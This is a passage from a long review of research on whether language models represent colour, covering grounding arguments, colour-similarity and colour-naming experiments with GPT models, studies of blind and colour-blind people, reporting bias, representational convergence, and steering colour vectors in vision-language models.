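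They propose two other conditions. A state must carry information about the thing, and selection or learning must have favoured the state because it carries that information. Text-only models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text, much as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on what others have told them. Fine-tuning can meet the second. People rate a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and further training favours answers like the ones they preferred. States that help produce true answers then persist because of how the world is. Images are neither necessary nor sufficient on this account, since a model could learn patterns in pixels without representing what they depict.

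Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate their case in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper. In a comment below the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that all the meaning still comes from people, who write the texts, set the targets and interpret the output. Stegemann adds that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that these models refer, not that they understand. The first objection is harder to answer for colour, because a rater who approves "ripe tomatoes are red" normally consults memory and not a tomato, so the training directly favours agreement with the rater. Whether this is enough for reference depends on how indirect a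 link to the world may be, and the theories of representation that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on were developed for animals with senses of their own.

### Giving a model a few colours to start from

If relations leave only a few labellings open, a model that knows the relations should need only a few examples to get the rest right. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, compare this to a person lost in the woods who learns which way is north and so also knows which way is south. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, all text-only models, on 367 colour names with RGB codes. Each prompt listed the codes and names of about 63 colours: the three primary and three secondary colours, and 57 shades close to one of these six. The model then had to name a code from elsewhere in the colour space, such as the code for navy blue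 after a prompt of mostly reds.

GPT-3 could have memorised the right answers, since tables of colour codes are common on the web, so Patel and Pavlick repeated the test after rotating the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. "Red" then had the wrong code, but its distances from the other colours were unchanged, as in the philosophers' thought experiment. Four labelled points that do not lie in one plane are enough to determine such a rotation in three dimensions, and the prompts contained far more. As a second control, Patel and Pavlick assigned the names to the codes at random, which destroyed the relations between the colours.

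| Model | Scoring | True codes | Rotated codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | first answer | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | any of three answers | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |

These figures come from the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives a conflicting figure of more than 40% for GPT-3's first answers about colour. The scoring was generous, as "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

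GPT-3 did about as well with rotated codes as with true ones, and *Representation in large language models* treats this as evidence that it was not using a look-up table. The result does rule out a memorised table of the true codes, but GPT-3 could have copied a name from a nearby example in the prompt. In a rotated space, the code for navy blue is still fairly close to the code for blue, and "blue" would count as correct. Copying requires no knowledge of colour. It works as well with rotated codes as with true ones and mostly fails with random ones, which matches the pattern in the table. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for their task. GPT-3's answers were on average 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random, but copying would also produce near misses. Correct names that were not in the prompt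 would be better evidence, but the scores do not count them separately.

The experiment does not contradict Bender and Koller, because the examples in the prompt supply the kind of pairing that they say text lacks. At most, it suggests that a model needs few such pairs. The codes are also text, so the experiment connects one set of expressions with another.

Coelho Mollo and Millière cite the colour task as a case in which success depends on how the world is, though they describe it in the reverse direction, from names to codes. The rotated condition counts against this. In that condition, an answer was correct if it agreed with the prompt, even though it was false of the colour that the code produces on a screen. GPT-3 gave correct answers just as often as in the unrotated condition.

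### From a colour wheel to colour names

Marjieh and colleagues gave their models much less help. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only three examples with human ratings, then asked for similarity ratings of colours presented as pairs of hex codes. GPT-4's ratings had the 0.89 correlation with people's ratings mentioned earlier, and the other two models' correlations were above 0.6. With interpolated colours added to the original 14, a map made from GPT-4's ratings formed a colour wheel.

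The wheel alone does not show which colour is which. Part of the wheel could come from comparing the numbers in the colour codes, as could part of the ring that Singh and Chopra found in hidden states. The human colour ratings came from an older study, so the training text may have included them. Marjieh and colleagues collected new ratings for pitch and consonants, which avoids this problem.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to the question, Marjieh and colleagues gave the models hex codes for the 330 Munsell chips and asked them to pick the best of 15 colour names. Agreement with human choices was measured by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groups sort the chips into the same categories and about 0 if they agree only by chance. In English, GPT-3 scored 0.39, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 and GPT-4 scored 0.59, while separate groups of people agreed with each other at about 0.74.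 GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

In Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues into *siniy* (blue) and *goluboy* (light blue), roughly as Russian speakers do. The codes were the same as in the English test, so they alone cannot explain the different boundaries. GPT-4 must have learned how each language divides the colours, which is part of a word's conceptual role. But the index compares only the groupings, and would not change if the names were swapped between groups. The evidence that GPT-4 also attaches the right names comes from the counts for particular words. For example, *siniy* was the main choice for 18 chips in GPT-4's answers and 29 in people's.

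Unlike the other two models, GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text. To see whether the images helped, Marjieh and colleagues compared its gain over the other models across the senses. The correlation rose by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. Images should help more with colour than with pitch, but the gains were similar, so the researchers attribute the improvement to richer training text. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because GPT-4 differed from its predecessors in many ways.

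### Matching colours without their names

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tested directly whether relations are enough to identify colours. They had ratings of how different 93 colours look from 426 people with ordinary colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes. Kawakita and colleagues then removed the labels from the tables and searched for the best way to fit one onto the other, by minimising

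Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² · Γ(i, k) · Γ(j, l)

D(i, j) is the difference between colours i and j in the human table, D′(k, l) is the difference between items k and l in the other table, and Γ(i, k) is how strongly the method pairs i with k. The sum is small if colours that are far apart in one table have partners that are far apart in the other.

Suppose both tables contain the three CIELAB distances above, 171, 176 and 259. The correct pairing has an error of 0. Swapping red and blue gives an error of 88² + 88², or 15,488, counting each pair of colours once. Swapping green and blue gives only 5² + 5², or 50, so a little noise could give this wrong pairing the smallest error. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times and kept the solution with the smallest error. They used the labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the method had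 paired with themselves.

| Compared with people with ordinary colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB-based formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's table fitted the human one so well that the method identified 85 of the 93 colours (91%), compared with 1.1% expected by chance. The symmetry that makes six ideal hues interchangeable is therefore absent from people's similarity ratings, or is too weak to prevent the match. This also makes a perfectly hidden inverted spectrum less plausible, if differences in experience show up in similarity judgments.

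The low scores are harder to interpret. If the method turned or mirrored the whole colour space, the score could be close to zero even though the two tables were very similar. This may be why a correlation of 0.71 goes with only 4 matches out of 93, and one of 0.77 with 85. The comparison with the colour formulas was also slightly unfair. People and GPT-4 both answered on a scale from 0 to 7, so pairs of very different colours all score near the top, whereas the formulas still distinguish between those pairs. Stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't affect a rank correlation, but it affects the error this method minimises. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not simply apply a standard colour formula. Their controls support this for the two unadjusted formulas, but not for a formula adjusted to the rating scale.

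Bender and Koller's argument depends on the premise that text lacks the information needed to pair words with things. GPT-4 cannot test this premise because it was trained on images, so the relevant result is GPT-3.5's. It matched 11 of 93 colours, well above chance but far too few to identify which colour is which. The gap between the two models could be due to training on images, model size or better training text. When Kawakita and colleagues showed colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, it matched slightly fewer colours than GPT-4 had from hex codes, so the match did not depend on direct visual input.

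The method doesn't answer Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to structure, because it identified the colours by fitting them to a table from people who had seen the colours. The ratings also don't reveal what is inside the model, whereas Piantadosi and Hill's view concerns relations between internal states. Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether GPT-4's internal representations of colour resemble those of humans.

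All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) applied a related method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but asked how strongly words relate to each sense, not how similar colours are. The two larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gave ratings closer to people's, although GPT-4o overrated hearing, touch and bodily sensation. The ring that Singh and Chopra found in newer models is closer to a replication, because they compared it with the same human colour ratings that Marjieh and colleagues used. But they labelled every colour before comparing distances, so they did not test whether relations alone identify the colours.

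### Bananas, blizzards and love

Associations between colours and other concepts also help to identify which colour is which, because rotating the colour wheel would pair bananas with blue. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, measured these associations for 70 concepts, from "banana" and "blizzard" to "love", and 71 colours spread across CIELAB. In earlier studies, 720 people had rated how strongly they associated each concept with colour patches on a screen. GPT-4 gave the same kind of rating for colours written as hex codes.

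For each concept, Mukherjee and colleagues correlated GPT-4's 71 ratings with the human averages. The mean correlation was 0.67, with a range from 0.08 to 0.93. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93 on average, so GPT-4 matched people much less closely than the two halves matched each other. Showing GPT-4 all 71 colour codes in advance made no difference (0.66), and averaging ten ratings helped only slightly (0.69). For fourteen fruits and vegetables, GPT-4's mean correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for an earlier method that used a network trained to colour in grey photographs.

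GPT-4's success depended on how specific a concept's colours are. "Carrot" is associated mainly with orange, whereas "bird" is just as concrete but has no dominant colour. GPT-4 did better with concrete concepts than with abstract ones, but concreteness no longer predicted its success once Mukherjee and colleagues took specificity into account. People also agreed less about concepts without specific colours, so part of the difference comes from the human ratings.

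The role of a colour in GPT-4's answers includes links to objects and even to abstract ideas, and these links roughly match the ones people make. This supports Piantadosi and Hill on an important point. However, the results do not help decide whether text alone is enough, because GPT-4 had also learned from images.

Mukherjee and colleagues point out that text itself can supply such links. Web pages contain code that sets the colours a browser draws, often next to prose about the thing in the picture. A page about bananas may include the word "banana" and the hex code of a yellow shape. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case in programming, where code may come with tests that specify a program's correct output for a given input. They accept that a learner could work out the meaning of the code from such tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and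 they count that as partial grounding. A hex code likewise specifies the light that a screen should emit, although a model that reads the code does not see that light.

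## Colour knowledge learned without sight

People blind from birth learn what "red" means from other people's speech and writing, much as a text-only model learns it from text. They are the best human comparison for such a model, but an imperfect one, because they can feel snow and the heat of a fire, they can ask questions, and they hear and read far less language than a model does in training. The philosopher John Locke doubted that language could give them any real grasp of colour. He argued that a blind person might learn to call marigolds "yellow" and still think the word described how marigolds feel.

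### The colour wheel in people who have never seen

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, asked 48 college students to judge the similarity of colours from their names alone. Sixteen had been totally blind since birth, 16 had lost their sight at about age 15, and 16 could see. Marmor mapped the judgments with multidimensional scaling, the method that Singh and Chopra later applied to hidden states. In all three groups, the names formed a circle that ran roughly from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet.

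Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, found less agreement. They had people rank the similarity of all pairs of nine hue names, and every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. These inconsistent findings partly prompted Saysani's (2017) doctoral thesis, *How the Blind "See" Colour*. Saysani again obtained approximate colour wheels, both from people blind from birth and people who had lost their sight later.

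Differences between individuals may explain some of the conflict. In 2021, Saysani and two co-authors published ratings by 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, who placed nine colour words on 17 scales such as cold–hot and unripe–ripe. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) reanalysed these ratings and measured how well the raters in each group agreed. Agreement was 0.49 in the sighted group and 0.35 in the blind group, where 1 means identical ratings. Only some of the blind participants answered much as sighted people do. A map based on a whole group's judgments can therefore show a colour wheel even when some members' own judgments don't form one.

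People with colour blindness provide another test, because they know the names of colours they cannot easily tell apart. Shepard and Cooper found that these people's rankings produced the ordinary colour wheel when they were given only the names, but that the wheel collapsed along its red–green direction when they judged the colours themselves. Saysani found the same collapse in people with severe colour blindness, but printing the name on each colour card undid it. They had learned from language how red and green differ, and this knowledge affected their judgments even while they were looking at the cards.

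### Why things have colours, and which colours they have

The colours of particular things are harder to learn without sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each group, they recorded how often people put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated these frequencies between the two groups.

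They also measured how easily sighted people can put each property into words. Their measure, Simpson's index, is roughly the chance that two descriptions picked at random are the same:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here nᵢ is the number of times people used description i, and N is the total number of descriptions given. If 18 people call a polar bear "white" and two call it "cream", D is (18 × 17 + 2 × 1)/(20 × 19), or 0.81.

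| Property | Simpson's index | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind people did worst on colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans in one pile and pigs and flamingos in another, while the blind group formed no such colour groups. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, since they would then have done best on colour, the easiest property to describe.

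Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. For example, 55% of the blind participants thought that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, compared with 20% of the sighted participants. (Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.) When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. This kind of inference fails for colour, because you can't infer that a polar bear is white from the fact that it is a bear. People may also talk less about the colours of animals, but Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this.

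Blind and sighted people agree much more about colour when an object has its colour for a reason. In a 2021 study by Kim and other colleagues, 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people named common colours for 54 objects. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while practically all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green "Enly" gems, which neither group could have seen or read about.

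Their explanations were similar too. About a third of each group said that natural things just are the colour they are, and about as many described a process such as photosynthesis. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility. In the National Eye Institute announcement *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People* (2021), Marina Bedny, who led the research, said that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

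Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) included a language model in the same kind of test in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, where many colours help to hold a child's attention, and an instruction manual, where they would distract. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. Individual sighted people's answers correlated with those of a separate sighted group at 0.72 on average, and blind people's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individuals in either group at about 0.50.

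The differences within pairs are a stricter test, because they show whether someone expects the fairy tale book to be more colourful than the manual, and by how much. On these differences, GPT-4 agreed with the blind group (0.60) but not significantly with the sighted group (0.23), although the two human groups agreed with each other (0.51). This would fit the idea that GPT-4 and blind people both rely on what language conveys. However, Hauptman and colleagues describe the model as trained only on text, while Marjieh and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues treat GPT-4 as having learned from images too. The version in this experiment, from June 2023, took only text as input, but it may still have learned from images.

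GPT-4's explanations don't show how it arrived at its answers either. When asked why it had given a manual a certain number of colours, it referred to the manuals it had "seen". The blind participants explained their answers by what colours are for, and the sighted ones often mentioned books they owned. GPT-4's training text included both kinds of explanation, so it could produce either one however it arrived at the number.

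### How blue comes to be cold

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied to the animal study that blind people might also pick up appearance from patterns of word use. Van Paridon and colleagues tested this idea on associations between colours and adjectives, such as blue with cold. They used fastText, the static word vectors that did well against larger models in the comparisons with CIELAB. To place blue on the scale from cold to hot, they subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" and measured how closely "blue" points in the resulting direction:

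score(blue) = cos(hot − cold, blue)

A negative score means that blue is nearer to cold. When the vectors were trained on American fiction, a one-standard-deviation rise in this score was associated with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Well-known pairs such as green and unripe explained little of this association. When van Paridon and colleagues controlled for how often people name a colour on hearing the adjective, the figures fell only to 0.58 and 0.37.

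Word vectors trained on fiction predicted the ratings better than vectors trained on news, talk shows or a web collection about ten times as large. Van Paridon and colleagues think this is because fiction is full of idioms in which people turn blue with cold or green with jealousy. But among 100 students, those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the fiction vectors' predictions.

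A later analysis by van Paridon and Lupyan, *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, added 130 sighted students and found smaller effects of 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people. The blind participants were the same twelve as before, so their drop from 0.46 to 0.33 must come from the analysis, which makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

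To find out where the vectors get their associations, the researchers deleted parts of the fiction collection and trained new vectors on the rest:

| Deleted sentences | Share of the text | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Those with both a colour word and one of the adjectives | 1% | no meaningful change |
| Those with a close neighbour in meaning of a colour word or adjective | 80% | weaker |
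| Those with a word that people link to both, such as "ice" for blue and cold | 31% | much weaker |

The linking words came from 100 other students, who were asked to name something that was, for example, both red and fast. Only 242 words came up at least twice for the same pair. Deleting the sentences that contained them did more damage than deleting 80% of the text, so the loss of training data can't be the main explanation, although deleting a random 31% would be a useful control. The first row parallels Karkada and colleagues' finding that the circle of months survived when the months' direct associations with each other were set to zero. Like months, colour words can get their associations through third words.

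Van Paridon and Lupyan also tracked which sentences moved "blue" towards its final place between "cold" and "hot". Very few of the 1,000 most influential sentences contained more than one of these three words. One of the 1,000 described cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine. It doesn't mention blue, but if other sentences connect the sea with blue, "blue" and "cold" end up closer together.

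These results show that the associations are available in text, but they don't show that blind people learn them by tracking word use. A blind person could also associate blue with cold by reasoning that ice is cold and that people call ice blue. The associations tend to be weaker in blind people than in sighted people. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

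### Colour metaphors in people and GPT-3.5

In *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), Nadler and colleagues compared adults with ordinary colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters and a language model. Participants chose colours for abstract concepts and for words without an established colour, including invented words. They also interpreted familiar metaphors, such as being "green with envy", and new ones, such as a meeting that "made him burgundy". The study included painters to test whether regular work with pigments makes a difference, and they explained the new metaphors best.

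The study tested GPT-3.5, the model that powered ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. It was nearly three years old when the study came out and is now several generations behind, so its failures are a poor guide to current models. The model's age doesn't affect the comparison between the human groups.

Colour-blind people and people with ordinary colour vision made very similar colour associations. GPT-3.5 shared fewer associations with either group than the groups shared with each other, according to Stanford University's account of the study (2025). It linked "math" with blue more strongly than people did, and it overwhelmingly linked the invented word "gricker" with green, perhaps partly because both words begin with "gr". According to USC Chan, the University of Southern California's occupational therapy division, GPT-3.5 also referred to bodily experience less often than people did,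 and it failed more often with new metaphors and at naming the opposite of a colour.

According to the Stanford account, the closeness of the two human groups is a sign that even limited experience of colour is key to understanding it. But colour-blind people also share a language, a culture and a kind of body with everyone else, which could also explain the closeness. Saysani's card experiment suggests that they fill gaps in their colour vision with what they know about the names. People blind from birth would have been a better test, because if their associations had also been closer to those of sighted people than to GPT-3.5's, experience of colour could not have been the reason.

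### Why texts mention green bananas

Blind people have trouble learning the colour of bananas, and a similar problem arises in text. People tend not to state the obvious, which distorts how text portrays the world, an effect researchers call reporting bias. Someone who buys yellow bananas writes "I bought bananas", but may well mention the colour if the bananas are green.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that people see 2,000 bananas, of which 90% are yellow, 8% green and 2% brown. Writers mention the colour of one in 200 yellow bananas and one in ten green or brown ones. They therefore mention 9 yellow, 16 green and 4 brown bananas, so 55% of the mentions are green and only 31% are yellow. A model that relied on these counts alone would complete "the banana is" with "green".

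Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, looked for this effect in the models of the time. They collected people's judgments of how the colours of 521 common objects are distributed, and compared these with the colours mentioned in text and the colours language models predicted. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with people's judgments. Models also trained on images did better. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

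Later results cast doubt on the word "inherently". *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), a follow-up, found that much larger models such as GPT-3 and PaLM named typical colours better than small ones and matched human judgments more closely. In 2025, Hauptman and colleagues wrote that modern language models readily give the colours sighted people expect, and that GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. Citing Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan's *Learning about color from language* (2025), they add that smaller models still make errors such as "green" for a banana.

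A plausible reason for the improvement is that a large text collection includes passages where it is useful to say that bananas are yellow. Picture books, encyclopedias and descriptions of paint do this, and a text may compare a yellow dress to a banana. A model that learns to give these texts more weight than passing remarks about unripe fruit can correct for the bias.

Blind people explain and predict colour well but often lack the arbitrary facts, whereas large models have the facts, even for animals that few people have seen, but it is less clear whether they understand colour. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether a model estimates the colours of a fairy tale book from the book's purpose or from the many descriptions it has stored. Invented objects, like those on Kim's island, would test this better than bananas, because a model could not have read about their colours.

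### Do text and images lead to the same representation?

If text can make up for missing images, models trained on text and models trained on images might form similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that as vision and language models get larger, the distances they assign between items become more alike. They suggest that both are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

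The main comparison used pictures with captions. It compared the list of pictures that a vision model places nearest to each picture with the list of captions that a language model places nearest to that picture's caption. The score was the fraction of items that appeared in both lists, so 1 would mean complete overlap. The best score in the paper was about 0.16, which is well above chance but far from complete overlap.

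The theory behind the hypothesis assumes that events in the world cause both images and text. A model that learns which things occur together can arrange its vectors so that their products match pointwise mutual information (PMI), apart from a constant. If images and text both recorded the same events completely, they would give the same PMI values and therefore the same arrangement of vectors. Reporting bias makes text an incomplete record. Suppose that 10% of coloured things are yellow and 20% are green in both photographs and text. With the invented figures for bananas, photographs would then give bananas a PMI of 3.2 with yellow and −1.3 with green (using base-2 logarithms), while text would give 1.6 and 1.5. A language model could still recover the difference, but not from these counts alone.

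Huh and colleagues also tested colour by making one map from how often colours occur close together in small photographs, and others from language models' representations of colour words. The maps had a layout similar to CIELAB's. This is weaker evidence for a common source than it looks, because neighbouring points in a photograph usually have almost the same colour. Most surfaces change colour gradually, so a map based on neighbouring points would put similar colours together whatever the photographs showed. Neighbouring words have no comparable tendency. A similar layout in a flat picture can also occur when the match is weak, like the one Loyola and colleagues measured in 2026.

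Several papers from 2026 dispute either the evidence or its interpretation. Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores for chance and found that most of the apparent convergence in whole tables of distances disappeared, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only in the nearest-neighbour measure. Colour words seem to show a different pattern, since Abdou and colleagues found a match in broad families of colours but not among close neighbours.

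*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data become similar but rejects the Platonic explanation, which is that they converge on the probability distribution of events in the world. The paper argues that representations can't converge to this distribution because it is not itself a representation. Knowledge of the distribution would be one, but the Platonic theory doesn't cover it.

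Another objection is that similarity can't show what a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the disjunction problem from philosophy, which arises when a state correlates with several things. A model's state for "yellow" may correlate with yellow things, with things that people describe as yellow, or with things in either group. As long as these coincide in the data, correlation can't show which one the state represents. Bananas help distinguish them because ripe bananas are yellow, but people seldom say so. The paper recommends studying what representations do in a task, which a comparison of distance tables leaves out.

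Prompts can also change how closely a text-only model resembles a vision model. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) told text-only models to "see" or "hear" what a text describes, without giving them any pictures or sounds. Telling the models to see brought their representations closer to those of a vision model, and telling them to hear brought their representations closer to those of an audio model. The researchers' later study of imagined scenes is consistent with these results.

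Wang and colleagues interpret this as bringing out structure that the models had already learned from text. The prompt may also help by countering reporting bias, people's tendency to leave obvious facts unsaid. A caption that mentions a banana usually leaves out its colour, but a model prompted to describe what it would see may write "yellow", and that word can then influence its later states.

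## Changing a colour inside a model

A probe may be able to read a colour from a model's hidden states even if the colour plays no part in the model's answers. Researchers therefore test whether the model uses the colour by steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model runs. Nobody appears to have published a steering test of the circle of hues in a text-only model. The clearest tests of colour come from vision-language models.

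### Subtracting red and adding blue

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, swapped colours with the following operation, where r and b are the vectors for red and blue, each of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·r)·r + (h·r)·b

The product h·r measures how much red the state h contains. The operation removes that amount of red and adds the same amount of blue. Suppose h is (5, 2, 3), red is (1, 0, 0) and blue is (0, 1, 0). The state contains 5 units of red, so removing them gives (0, 2, 3), and adding 5 units of blue gives (0, 7, 3). The third number, which might encode the object's shape, stays the same.

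Real colour vectors overlap. If blue were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the result would be (3, 6, 3), which still contains 3 of the 5 units of red. The more alike two colour vectors are, the more of the old colour remains. Many other methods only add a multiple of one vector, h′ = h + α·b, and the researchers have to choose the strength α.

Adding a large enough vector in any direction can change a model's answer, so a steering experiment needs a control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how to change the language a model writes in, describes the usual control, a random vector scaled to the same length as the edit. In the first example above, the edit (−5, 5, 0) has a length of about 7.1, so the control would add a random vector of that length. In a state of 2,048 numbers, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept's direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.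 If random vectors produce the predicted answer as often as the colour vector does, the colour vector has no special role.

### Sixty photographs and 300 swaps

Savietto and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model's vision network turns an image into 256 vectors and passes them to the language model. The researchers obtained colour vectors from synthetic images of one coloured shape on a white background. They varied the shape and its position but used a single shade for each colour. To get the vector for red, they averaged the image vectors for red shapes and subtracted the average over all the concepts.

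They also trained probes to detect each colour in scenes with several shapes and used the probes' weights as colour vectors. For a third set, they kept only the main directions along which the probe vectors differed.

The test used 60 real photographs, ten for each of six colours. The model had to name the colour of the main object in one word, first without any edit and then after a swap. There were ten swaps for each of the 30 ordered pairs of colours, or 300 in all. A swap succeeded only if the model gave the name of the new colour, so "lime" did not count as green.

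| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at detecting colours | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Successful swaps, probe vectors | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Successful swaps, main directions of the probe vectors | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Successful swaps, averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

Savietto and colleagues do not report a control with random vectors, but their strict measure partly makes up for this. If a swap merely made the model pick one of the other five colours at random, it would name the intended one 20% of the time. The averages did far better in all three models. Similar swaps of shapes in photographs succeeded at most 26% of the time, so the operation doesn't automatically make a model name whatever the researchers inject.

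Savietto and colleagues changed the image vectors where they enter the language model, which limits what the result can show. All of the language model's information about the photograph passes through that point, so a model that names colours correctly must use colour information there. More surprisingly, one direction per colour, taken from flat synthetic shapes, was enough to change the answer for real objects in varied light. The swaps also went all the way from one colour to another, so they don't test whether the model uses the positions between colours.

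### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

The averages show that Qwen and Gemma use colour, but Savietto and colleagues might have concluded the opposite if they had tried only probe vectors. One failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a concept, because the researchers may have pushed in the wrong direction.

The best direction for reading a colour can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is colour plus glare, with colour equal to 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is glare alone. A red object with a glare of 3 has the state (4, 3), and a blue one with the same glare has (2, 3). Subtracting the second number from the first leaves only the colour, so a probe with the weights (1, −1) identifies every colour correctly. But the average red and blue states differ only in the first number. Moving the red state along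 that difference gives (2, 3), the correct blue state. Moving it along the probe's direction until the probe's output is −1 gives (3, 4), which is blue with more glare. In a state with thousands of numbers, a probe may make many such corrections, and moving the state along its direction may then mostly change things other than colour.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this difference in three language models. They tested a series of directions between a probe of this kind and the plain difference between averages:

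w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how states vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as the probe in the example does, while a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. Each direction was applied at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference between averages or closer to it than the best direction for probing was. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result supports the explanation for colour only by analogy.

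In the colour study, the probes and the averages came from different kinds of image, which may account for part of the gap. The type of probe also matters. In another test, Savietto and colleagues tried to change one combination of colour and shape into another, for example a red square into a blue triangle, without affecting a third object. In Qwen, their main probe detected such combinations with 99.9% accuracy but produced no successful swaps. A simpler probe that averaged over the whole image was only 88.3% accurate, but its vectors worked in 53.5% of swaps.

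### A circle that bunches at green

Savietto and colleagues also made vectors for 100 hues, spaced evenly by angle on the HSV colour wheel used in many image editors. The vectors formed a ring, but those for hues that English speakers call green lay close together. This uneven spacing violates the condition in the theorem by Modell and colleagues that similarity falls off at the same rate all the way round. The arrangement was almost the same in all three models, and the correlations between their similarity tables were at least 0.93.

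Savietto and colleagues attribute the bunching to language, and compare it to categorical perception in people, where colours with the same name seem more alike than equally different colours with different names. They leave open whether the language model causes the bunching. They took the vectors from the output of the vision network, before the language model had processed them, so language could have influenced the vectors only through training.

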